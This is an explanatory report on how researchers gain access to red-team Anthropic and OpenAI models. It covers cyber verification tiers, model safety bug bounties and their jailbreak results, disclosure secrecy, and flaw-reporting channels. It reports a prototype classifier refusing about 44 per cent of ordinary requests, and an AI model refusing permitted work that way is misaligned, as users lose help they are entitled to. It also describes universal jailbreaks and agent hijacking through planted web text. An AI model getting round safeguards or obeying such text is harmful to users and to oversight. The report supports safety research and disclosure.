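Red Team Access is much harder to get. An established testing firm needs one item of proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A small firm without one must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and supply a redacted report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to review applications within two weeks, though it warned in October that reviews were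 taking longer. It sets no target for Specialized Access reviews. The US government takes part in Specialized Access reviews, so a European grid operator's red team might need a foreign government's help to use the model fully on its own equipment.

OpenAI seems to have vetted government applicants the same way as commercial customers, according to an unnamed source cited in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic's usage policy allows it to agree different restrictions with certain government customers to suit their public mission and legal powers. Those contracts change what a government may use Claude for, but don't give outsiders a way to get permission to test it.

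### What the schemes unblock

Approval loosens some safeguards, but both companies still apply their usage policies to verified users. Anthropic described how this worked before the tiers in an email to a successful applicant on 2 September 2026, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* It would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug-bounty work by default. It would still block ransomware, large-scale data theft, and the systems that criminals use to control hacked computers. Anthropic also warned that it might still block approved users' legitimate work by mistake, and provided a form for reporting such blocks.

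The October rules are stricter about penetration testing, which now belongs to Red Team Access, so an individual can no longer apply to have it unblocked on the newest models. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service with traffic until it fails), mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

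OpenAI also gives individuals less access than it gives organisations. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several general models, including GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Daybreak Red users get fewer refusals on those two, along with access to models that OpenAI built for cybersecurity. Businesses can apply for Red, but OpenAI doesn't take applications from individuals, though a few may have it as an exception. Approved users must switch Daybreak on, and may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test.

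Neither scheme permits anyone to attack the provider's own safeguards. Joining one might even spoil a safeguard tester's results. If she found that Claude would write an exploit on a verified account, she would learn little about whether it would do the same for an ordinary customer.

A security professional's verification for cyber work doesn't cover biology. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, named in its usage policy, with its own criteria for applicants. The company's biology safeguards stay in place in all three cyber tiers.

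### How people lose access

Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. By default, it requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Verified users therefore give up some privacy that outside evaluators may keep. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic doesn't mention an appeal for users whose access it withdraws.

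People can also lose access without misusing anything. If an organisation has more users than it was approved for under Red Team or Specialized Access in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose access until the number falls. OpenAI told existing individual users to set up stronger account security, including a hardware key, by 1 October 2026 or lose access. In the OpenAI forum post *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had been in the scheme since April said their work email address was not eligible for the new security settings. Support staff suggested using a personal address. The user opened a new account and completed the identity check, but still got a message that the check had failed or the account was ineligible.

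The August 2026 lockout, which OpenAI blamed on a technical error, was a different problem. Users described it in a thread on the company's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). One had used Daybreak Blue without trouble until 18 August. On 19 August, OpenAI's programming tool Codex returned an error saying that the model was not supported on that kind of account. The verification page showed the same message about a failed check or an ineligible account.

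Another user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, lost access a day after receiving a welcome email. After they pressed the button to restart verification, their account appeared as unverified or ineligible. OpenAI's support staff passed the case to a specialist.

These are the users' own reports, and they don't show how many people lost access or for how long. They support OpenAI's explanation, because the company seems unlikely to have approved someone and then deliberately rejected them the next day. The users also say that verifying again did not restore access, which matters to anyone who relies on such a scheme. OpenAI used the same message for a failed check and an ineligible account, so users could not tell whether the cause was a fault or a decision about them.

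### The November 2026 usage policy

Anthropic's latest usage policy does not appear to change any exception for research. The revisions mostly concern other subjects. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* describes new wording on deceptive campaigns, weapons components and tracking people without their consent. The exemption for security research is not new. When Anthropic updated the policy in August 2025, it said it still supported finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent.

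Anthropic's new ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty towards models might worry people who test them. Some tests involve long, hostile conversations, because a model may behave differently under pressure. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, the company said that testing and research remain permitted and that Claude will mainly enforce the rule by ending conversations. The rule itself doesn't mention research, so a researcher would have to argue that the hostility was not needless, which should be easy if the study has a written plan.

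Two other rules in the current policy are likely to affect researchers more. Anthropic bans using a second account to get around a suspension, so a suspended researcher who opens one to finish a study breaks the policy again. It also requires prior authorisation to train an AI model on Claude's output. A researcher who collects harmful answers to train a program that detects them may therefore need permission for the training as well as the jailbreaks.

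### A student, a penetration tester and an evaluator

The doctoral student with the phishing test has the fewest options. She can apply for credits, which would pay for her requests but not protect her account. If her supervisor works closely with someone at Anthropic, that person can ask the company to exempt her. Otherwise she can apply to the bounty or to OpenRouter. She could probably get Defense Access if she did security work, but it wouldn't help because it doesn't authorise jailbreaking and would change the safeguards she wants to measure.

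A self-employed penetration tester has a clearer route, but with more paperwork. Individuals can get Defense Access, but it isn't meant for penetration testing, so the tester must apply as a business for Red Team Access. A one-person firm can't qualify by having two certified testers, but it could qualify with a recent credit for a vulnerability in the firm's name. Client work then requires a second approval from Anthropic, which usually takes about a week. Independent bug-bounty work doesn't need this second approval. When working for a client, the tester must review everything before the client sees it, and the client may not use the model directly.

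OpenAI also allows tests on other people's systems if the tester has explicit authorisation, but it forbids sharing access with clients. The tester would still need to be admitted to Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals from the most advanced models, and signing a contract with OpenAI does not guarantee admission.

A contracted evaluator gets much more than either of them. The evaluator may see a model before its release, when the developer can still fix any flaws they find, and doesn't need an automated system to recognise them as a researcher. But an outsider can't simply apply for this, and the evaluator's freedom to publish depends on the terms they negotiate. An American evaluator working only under a contract would want a clause like the promise against retaliation in the EU's code of practice.

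### Should providers choose their own critics?

A company that decides who may attack its safeguards can exclude the people most likely to embarrass it. Anthropic chooses which research topics to fund and doesn't explain its rejections. It considers exemptions only for people who already work with its staff. There is no evidence that it has used these powers against hostile researchers, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it had. Depending on a friendly employee could also make researchers more cautious, since they might lose the exemption for their next paper if they publish a harsh one.

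The case for vetting starts from the dual-use problem. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI argued that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". This is a good argument for the cyber schemes, which give verified users help with exploits that the provider refuses to everyone else. It would be reckless to give that help to anyone who claimed to be a professional.

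Vetting can deter researchers. Techzine pointed out that Anthropic's identity checks on consumer accounts could leave the company with a scan of the user's ID, a photo or video, and a template of their face. Applicants to the cyber programme also provide ID and may have to take a selfie. These requirements are a serious obstacle for researchers who work under pseudonyms. Others may leave. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that some security researchers were moving from locked-down American models to open ones, including Chinese ones. A provider can't monitor someone who runs a model on their own computer, so checks that drive people away also reduce how much activity it can monitor.

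The argument is weaker for testing safeguards. A student who jailbreaks the public version of Claude uses the same model as every other customer, with the same safeguards. An exemption mainly lets her keep trying after Anthropic would have closed an ordinary account. Suspensions are part of the protection against misuse, and an exemption would also help an abuser avoid them, so some vetting is reasonable.

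But it is hard to justify making that vetting less accessible than the vetting for Defense Access. An independent bug hunter can show a passport, ask Anthropic to loosen its safeguards, and expect an answer in about two days. A student who wants the safeguards left on needs a collaborator at the company before she can ask for an exemption. Anthropic says it doesn't exempt participants in the researcher programme because the programme is free and high-volume and has to stay sustainable. That is a fair reason not to attach an exemption to every grant of credits, but it doesn't explain why there is no separate application. Anthropic already checks identities through an online portal where applicants choose from a list of programmes. It could add a programme for safeguard research, ask applicants for the kind of plan that OpenRouter requires, and keep stricter rules for dangerous subjects such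 as biological weapons.

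## How do bounties for model safety flaws work, and what have they found?

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders to break some of their models' safeguards. Anthropic's bounty is also the most direct way for a researcher who knows nobody at the company to get permission to attack Claude. But the permission is narrow. The largest rewards go to universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer questions about biological weapons, and participants must keep their findings secret. The published results suggest that skilled attackers need tens of hours to get past most of Anthropic's biology safeguards, but they provide almost no evidence about other harms.

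### One submission to Anthropic's bounty

Suppose the doctoral student with the phishing jailbreak finds that it also gets Claude to answer questions about pathogens that Claude should refuse. She could report it to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), whose terms date from 16 March 2026. The programme pays only for answers to harmful questions about biology, so the phishing emails would earn her nothing.

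She fills in an application form, and Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive. If it accepts her, she gets an invitation through HackerOne, signs a non-disclosure agreement and opens a developer account with an email address from HackerOne. Anthropic then gives her free access to a test copy of its most advanced model, with the same classifiers as the live version. She may use the copy only for "authorized red-teaming activities", so her attacks on it presumably satisfy the usage policy's requirement for prior authorisation. She can't use it for her phishing study because, according to a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, participants may test only the eight biology questions that the company gives them. Anthropic also monitors their attempts and trains on them, so it can learn even from failed attempts.

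The bounty targets Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are safeguard classifiers trained on examples that a model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explained in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how Anthropic graded attacks on them. An unprotected model answered each of eight questions, and another model turned those answers into a checklist of key information. An automated grader counted how much of the checklist each jailbroken answer covered, and the answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unprotected model's. An attack that passed on more than five questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

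Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak and less for one that gets fewer questions answered or draws out less detail. In recent campaigns it added 5 per cent for each additional answer with at least 75 per cent of the unprotected model's detail. It decides what qualifies at its "sole criteria and discretion", and the terms mention no appeal. The February risk report gives the maximum as $45,000, and neither document explains the difference.

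The student may tell people that the programme exists and that she takes part in it. Without Anthropic's express permission, she may not disclose:

- any jailbreak or vulnerability, even one that Anthropic has fixed;
- the test questions;
- details of the classifiers and other safeguards;
- information about the models she tested;
- the identity of other participants;
- anything else about the programme.

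The terms set no date on which these restrictions end. Anthropic, for its part, may use, share and publish whatever she submits, indefinitely.

### OpenAI's public bounty

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, covers a wider range of flaws but leaves out most jailbreaks. OpenAI lists three main areas.

The first is AI agents, which browse the web or use other software on someone's behalf. OpenAI pays for reports of attacks in which an outsider plants text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's data. It also pays for reports of its agents doing something forbidden on OpenAI's website at scale, or causing other plausible and material harm.

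OpenAI's bounty also covers proprietary information, including any that a model reveals about its reasoning, and account integrity, which includes ways to evade a suspension or ban. Researchers can therefore earn a reward for reporting ways around the kind of ban that many of them fear.

Under OpenAI's bounty rules, an agent hijack qualifies only if it works at least half the time. This threshold makes sense for engineers, who have to trigger a fault before they can fix it and then confirm that the fix worked, but it makes less sense as a measure of danger. If an attacker hides instructions on a web page that 1,000 agents read, and the attack works one time in ten, it still hijacks about 100 agents. The threshold is also hard to apply to attacks that work about half the time. Ten successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 30 to 70 per cent, and OpenAI's announcement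 doesn't specify how many attempts a researcher should make.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written during OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, argues that the 50 per cent threshold is far too high because an attack that works in only one scenario can do serious damage. The post also quotes a more flexible passage in the programme's rules, which accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the result is serious and the researcher can show it was not a fluke. It is unclear how this passage fits with the threshold.

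OpenAI excludes jailbreaks mostly because they are hard to fix. According to the same post, the rules describe disallowed content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI as saying that the programme rewards "bug fixes" and cannot reward requests for general product improvements. OpenAI also excludes bypasses that do no demonstrable harm, such as making a model rude or getting information anyone could find with a search engine. It may still pay for other flaws case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

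The harmlessness argument is reasonable, but the argument about fixes is weaker. A jailbreak that exposes dangerous information matters even if retraining takes months, and a company can't start retraining until it knows about the jailbreak. OpenAI accepts this for biology, where it pays for jailbreaks through a separate programme.

According to the forum post, the public bounty had rewarded only six vulnerabilities by mid-2026, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before the public launch. By comparison, OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The most likely explanation for the low number of safety rewards, according to the forum post,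 is that the systems are robust. Other possible explanations it lists are that few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was reluctant to pay. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish its rejections.

OpenAI also offers more for conventional security vulnerabilities, with a maximum payment more than three times its highest reward for a jailbreak. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reported that the company raised that maximum to $172,000, including bonuses, in November 2026.

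### OpenAI's private biology bounty

OpenAI began paying for biology jailbreaks in short rounds. In July, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered a reward for one prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set another ten-question challenge, with $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten questions answered using several prompts.

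The terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, were narrower in some ways. They covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex. There were only five questions, but a single prompt had to get the model to answer all of them in a new conversation without triggering OpenAI's moderation. Only the first person to succeed would get the full $25,000, and OpenAI could decide whether to pay anyone who found a different universal jailbreak later.

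On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned these rounds into a continuous private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme covered GPT-5.6 from the start and GPT-5.5 until 27 July, and OpenAI tells participants about later changes. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, already have a ChatGPT account, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the GPT-5.5 round, that agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

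OpenAI does not appear to have published results from any of these rounds. Its July announcement does not give the number of participants, hours, successes or payments. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted more people to try, or because someone had succeeded and it wanted to test its fixes.

### What Anthropic's challenges found

In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports the results of the first large test. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417).

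The participants submitted 113 reports. None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though nine got that much detail on more than six. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work.

The result is less impressive because the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary requests to Claude, which would make it very hard to sell. The grading was imperfect too. Sharma and colleagues thought many high-scoring answers had exploited the grading checklist and were much less useful than an unprotected model's, so the scores may overstate how much dangerous information got out.

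In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try in a week-long demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons, described in its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case of one. The four shared $55,000.

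The public succeeded and the invited experts failed, but the results are not directly comparable because the two tests used different questions and apparently different versions of the safeguards. The demonstration also made the attackers' task easier. Attackers learned almost at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to what it saw.

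After another invited round, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced on 22 May that participants would move to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. That bounty developed into the current programme, which had averaged more than 100 active hackers a month by February 2026.

The most recent detailed results come from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared four versions of the classifiers in January 2026. In the table, a jailbreak is universal if it got answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as the unprotected model's.

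| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Classifier that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None |
| Version built for everyday use | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | 0.5 | None |

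The version built for everyday use withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks and flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests. This is a large practical improvement on the 2024 prototype, because the safeguards seem to have stayed strong while keeping Claude usable.

The ranking of the four versions is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be luck. The differences among the three newer versions could also easily be chance. The tests weren't identical either, since Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before the last two tests, and the classifiers protected different models. But taken together, the newer versions look better than the old one, with eight high-risk vulnerabilities in almost a million attempts.

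Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report no similar success against the everyday version, but don't say whether the same experts tried to jailbreak it.

FAR.AI, an outside non-profit that researches AI security, ran the same 1,500 attacks against later models from four companies, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas. It found 448 universal jailbreaks of xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

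FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques, so it tested the models against a minimum standard, and its results do not show that Claude or GPT would resist an inventive attacker. It also has some connection to Anthropic, having tested versions of the company's classifiers, for which Cunningham and colleagues thank it. Still, its results let the public compare providers, which no company's bounty does.

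### What a biology bounty misses

A bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology measures roughly how long participants need to get a particular set of answers from a particular model. A company could do well on that test and still have a chatbot that gives women worse career advice than it gives men. Showing this bias requires comparing many conversations. It also doesn't require a jailbreak, because ordinary users already get the biased advice.

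The same is true of self-harm, where the worst failures may come late in a long conversation with someone in distress, who has no reason to attack the safeguards or collect a list of forbidden facts. OpenAI's public bounty covers agents that leak their users' data, a serious threat to privacy, but its listed categories don't include models that reveal a stranger's personal details in an ordinary answer. A researcher could ask OpenAI to consider such a case individually, but would have to propose a specific fix for a problem that may require retraining the model. Anthropic has a separate HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but bias and self-harm still have no bounty.

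Even within biology, people disagree about whether universal jailbreaks are the right target. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic's first challenge asked for a single method that worked on every question. He thought a method that worked on only some would still reveal a worrying gap.

Anthropic in effect replies that making a biological weapon takes many steps. It expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and to be unable to tell when one is wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers about every step in a ten-step process would be about 0.6 per cent.

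That calculation depends heavily on who the attacker is. A trained biologist might already know nine of the steps and need help with only one, in which case a partial jailbreak would be enough. Anthropic concedes in its risk report that it is uncertain whether short exchanges could substantially help even a non-expert. Its sliding scale partly answers Willison, because the company now pays for partial jailbreaks, but it has also cut rewards for less universal attacks to push people towards universal ones.

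The rewards also affect the results because the first challenge paid participants once an answer was half as detailed as the unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for anything better. Sharma and colleagues list this as a limitation of the study. Someone who hopes to use or sell a jailbreak might keep trying to improve it.

Free access also attracts people who aren't testing anything. Anthropic stopped giving out general credits in its later campaigns, partly to prevent misuse. It excluded from its participant count anyone whose requests the classifiers rarely blocked.

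A bounty on a test copy also can't show whether the safeguards are switched on everywhere else. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 until April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers, which about 50,000 people could access. Anthropic's bounty was running for almost all of that time, but no participant could have found the gap by attacking the test copy. Anthropic also exempts some customers from the classifiers, including a large life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, and an attacker who stole one of those accounts would not need a jailbreak.

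### Does the secrecy protect the public?

There is a good case for keeping a working biology jailbreak secret, because publishing one could help someone make a weapon, and the provider may need months to train a model that resists it. The questions deserve some protection too, because they show which information the company considers most dangerous. If they leaked, the company would also have to write new ones before it could run a fair test. Publishing details of the classifiers would save attackers time.

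These reasons don't justify every restriction in the agreements. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose a flaw even after the company has fixed it, and sets no date after which they may. There is reason to withhold the prompt itself, because a repaired jailbreak can still be dangerous when reworded or used on another company's model. But the rule also covers the fact that the flaw existed and how long it took to repair.

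Under OpenAI's GPT-5.5 terms, participants couldn't even reveal their correspondence with the company, so a researcher who thought OpenAI had ignored a serious report or refused to pay for a valid one could not show anyone the emails. This secrecy clearly shields OpenAI from complaints, and there is no obvious way it helps protect the public from biological weapons.

Anthropic's rule also seems to stop participants from warning other companies, although its disclosure policies for ordinary vulnerabilities allow such warnings. A participant who found that a jailbreak also worked on Gemini would apparently need Anthropic's consent to tell Google. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another, so delaying a warning could harm the public, which the secrecy is supposed to protect.

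The arrangement is also one-sided because the company chooses which results to publish. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its number of failures and mentioning the experts who broke the two-stage version. A company can also publish nothing, as OpenAI has done. In either case, the testers can't correct a misleading summary.

A narrower agreement would keep secret only the prompts, harmful answers, test questions and details of working safeguards. Participants could still report how many questions they got through, how long it took, when the company responded and whether it paid, perhaps after a short delay for urgent repairs. They could also warn other affected providers in confidence. FAR.AI's counts show that the public can learn how well a model resists attack without learning how to attack it.

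## What happens to a model safety report made outside any programme?

A researcher who belongs to no bounty or access programme signs no secrecy agreement, but she gets very few promises when she reports a flaw. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of security faults within three business days, but for jailbreaks it asks for enough detail to replicate the problem and makes no clear promise to reply. A free tool called FLARE-AI is meant to make it easier to report a flaw to several companies at once, but it can't make them respond.

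### Which address to use

Suppose the doctoral student with the phishing jailbreak decides to email Anthropic. The company's documents give two addresses for model flaws, usersafety@anthropic.com and modelbugbounty@anthropic.com.

Anthropic invited reports at the older address, usersafety, in August 2024, when it announced a bounty for model safety flaws. On 25 October 2024 it switched to modelbugbounty in the disclosure programme it then ran on HackerOne. It updated both that programme and its website policy on 14 February 2025, but gave a different address in each. Anthropic still gives modelbugbounty in its bounty policy of 7 May 2026, but usersafety in the Transparency Hub it updated on 23 July 2026.

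Both addresses therefore appear in current documents. The student should probably use usersafety, because Anthropic's more recent document lists it as the place for any user to report safety issues and jailbreaks. Copying modelbugbounty on the email would have no downside.

She may also find several reporting forms. One, described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), is open to anyone but accepts only universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. The HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 might suit her if her method works on that model, though it is unclear whether phishing emails count. For ordinary users, Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* describes a report button on shared conversations and a form for output that breaks the usage policy or local law. These suit someone reporting one harmful answer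 better than someone with a method for producing hundreds. Anthropic also reserves the right, after a warning, to stop processing notices from people who often send "manifestly unfounded" ones.

The safety mailbox is easy to miss. In the standard file that websites use for security contacts, Anthropic lists the disclosure policy and the HackerOne form for security faults, but no address for model flaws. Anyone who looks there for a way to report a model flaw will therefore find the wrong form.

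Other companies' channels are confusing too. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, using versions they read between July 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI had one form for harmful content and another for security researchers, and some problems seemed to fit both. Google distinguished four kinds of prompt attack, accepted three in its reward programme, and sent complaints about content elsewhere. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

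### What Anthropic promises the sender

The table compares what Anthropic promises someone who reports a security fault with what it promises someone who emails about a model flaw. It draws on the website policy of February 2025 and the bounty policy of May 2026.

| | Security fault, through HackerOne | Model flaw, by email |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Within three business days | No clear promise |
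| Investigation | Prompt evaluation, and steps towards a fix if Anthropic confirms the fault | No clear promise, though Anthropic wants reports so that it can improve its models |
| Progress updates | Best efforts | No clear promise |
| Credit | In any public disclosure by Anthropic, if the reporter agrees | No clear promise |
| Payment | Possible | None offered |
| Legal protection | Safe harbour, if Anthropic accepts the reporter's good faith | Probably none |

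The student should not count on the promises in the middle column, because both policies exclude jailbreaks. She also has less privacy, because an email reveals at least an address, whereas the HackerOne form allowed anonymous reports when Longpre and colleagues examined it.

Anthropic's employees are better protected than outside researchers when they raise safety concerns. According to the Transparency Hub, employees have an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the company's safety commitments, and a policy against retaliation. Anthropic describes the mailbox for outside reports on the same page but mentions neither protection. Employees have more to lose, which is a good reason to protect them, but a researcher who depends on her Claude account may also hesitate to admit in writing that she has jailbroken the model.

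It is harder to establish how companies treat these reports in practice. In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) said that people who find a flaw tend either to keep quiet because they don't know where to report it, to email one company, or to post it on social media so that nobody else gets the credit first. This is an informed impression rather than a count. The later comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers forms and stated policies and did not involve sending test reports to measure how many got an answer.

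Someone who reports a security flaw can at least learn why a company rejected the report. In its May 2026 bounty policy, for example, Anthropic warned that it would probably close reports about one group of Claude Code faults as duplicates because it was already working on a general fix. Someone who emails about a jailbreak and hears nothing can't tell whether Anthropic is working on the problem, has dismissed the report, or hasn't read it.

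### Why triage is difficult

Even a company that reads every email promptly would struggle to triage many of them, because reports of model flaws often lack the facts needed to decide how urgent they are and who should deal with them. "Claude" could mean any of several models and versions, with or without extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers). The user may have reached it through Anthropic's website, the API, or another company's product, such as Cursor. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need all this information, and also the user's location, because different laws may apply. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the reporter to guess what else to include.

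Staff may also fail to reproduce a real flaw because the model's answers vary. Suppose the student's jailbreak works 10 times in 200 attempts, or 5 per cent of the time. If an engineer tries it ten times, there is about a 60 per cent chance that every attempt will fail, and the engineer may reasonably close the report. The engineer would need 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the jailbreak work at least once. The engineer can work out how many attempts to make if the student states her success rate, but not if she sends only her best transcript.

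Once staff have reproduced a flaw, they still have to decide who should repair it. The fix might be to retrain the model, adjust a classifier or change the product, and each may be a different team's job. The reporter can rarely help, because she can't see whether the training data, user feedback or the provider's hidden instructions caused the behaviour. Academics raised this objection when the designers of FLARE-AI showed them a draft form that included a question about the cause.

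People may not agree that the behaviour is a flaw. The organisers of a red-teaming event at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference, addressed this by giving participants a written description of what the model was for. Participants had to support their reports with statistics, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues present the event as proof that this arrangement is feasible. A commercial provider could copy much of it, but would have to publish a fairly precise account of how its model should behave and let outsiders overrule its staff.

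No single company is obviously responsible for a flaw that affects several. Longpre and colleagues report that AI researchers repeatedly asked them where to send such flaws, and that the answer was often to send them to several places, each with its own form. They found little evidence that AI developers passed reports on to competitors. A company has a commercial reason not to, since the warning helps a rival and may reveal a weakness in the company's own product. Responsibility is also unclear when someone finds a flaw in an app built on another company's model, because the app's maker and the model's developer can each reasonably think the other should fix it.

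### The 2025 proposal

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a plan for dealing with these problems. The plan comes from a 2025 paper by 34 authors at 24 organisations and has separate requirements for researchers, AI companies and a new coordinating body.

Researchers would follow a checklist of good practice and send each flaw in a standard report. The report would identify the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policies it violates, and carry tags that help staff set priorities. For harmful output, it would also include statistics on how often the output appears. Those statistics would help the engineer with the 5 per cent jailbreak a great deal, but collecting them would put the student's account at risk.

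AI companies would therefore have to protect researchers by setting rules of engagement and promising not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher had broken them. This is better for researchers than letting the company alone decide whether they acted in good faith, as Anthropic does. But Longpre and Appel's summary mentions only legal action, whereas the 2024 safe-harbour proposal also covered account suspensions. Without protection from suspension, researchers could still lose their accounts for collecting the better statistics that companies would be asking them for.

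Companies would also replace the safety mailbox with a disclosure programme that covers safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and ideally pays for reports of some flaws. Reporters could remain anonymous and still talk to the company while it reproduced and fixed the flaw, which is awkward by email. Longpre and Appel suggest HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Humane Intelligence as platforms. Staff from all three co-wrote the paper, so the recommendation isn't independent, but the argument against relying on a mailbox doesn't depend on the choice of platform.

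Finally, a new AI Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports and pass them to everyone who could help. A report of a jailbreak might go to several model developers. A report of a flaw caused by poisoned training data might also go to the supplier of the data and the makers of apps built on the model. The centre would decide how long to wait before sensitive flaws are published and consider companies' requests for more time.

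The centre is the most ambitious part of the plan and the hardest to put into practice. It would hold details of many unrepaired flaws, so it would attract attackers. Competing companies would have to trust it, and somebody would have to pay for staff who understand both the technology and the harms. It would have no power over a company that ignored it, unless a government gave it some. Even so, a student could find one well-known centre much more easily than the right mailbox at each of five companies.

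### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is an open-source web form that puts part of this plan into practice without creating a centre. It accepts reports of any kind of AI flaw or incident in any company's system. It is available as an online demonstration, and several people who worked on the 2025 paper helped build it.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
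- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form directs them to the appropriate authorities and blocks the normal submission. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime, even when it is meant as evidence. Of the 12 existing systems compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance about this.

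The other two answers determine which of four types the report is: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Later questions depend on the type, so someone reporting an accidental fault doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven fields in total, and the form run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, had 53.

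The reporter can download the finished report and send it herself, in which case FLARE-AI stores nothing on its servers. Otherwise, the software suggests recipients based on her answers, such as the developer of a model she has named. She chooses from dozens of companies, public agencies and databases, and FLARE-AI delivers the report through a direct software connection or the recipient's official email address. The report is in a format that other programs can read, and FLARE-AI can convert it for recipients that organise their records differently.

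This spares the reporter a lot of repetitive work and gives the engineer a more useful report, but it doesn't change what happens afterwards. A report that FLARE-AI sends by email may well reach the same safety mailbox the student could have written to herself, and the company has made no new promise to answer it.

### A sample report

The report below describes a harmless, invented flaw in two invented chatbots. It includes the main kinds of information that FLARE-AI collects, but is not an exact copy of the form.

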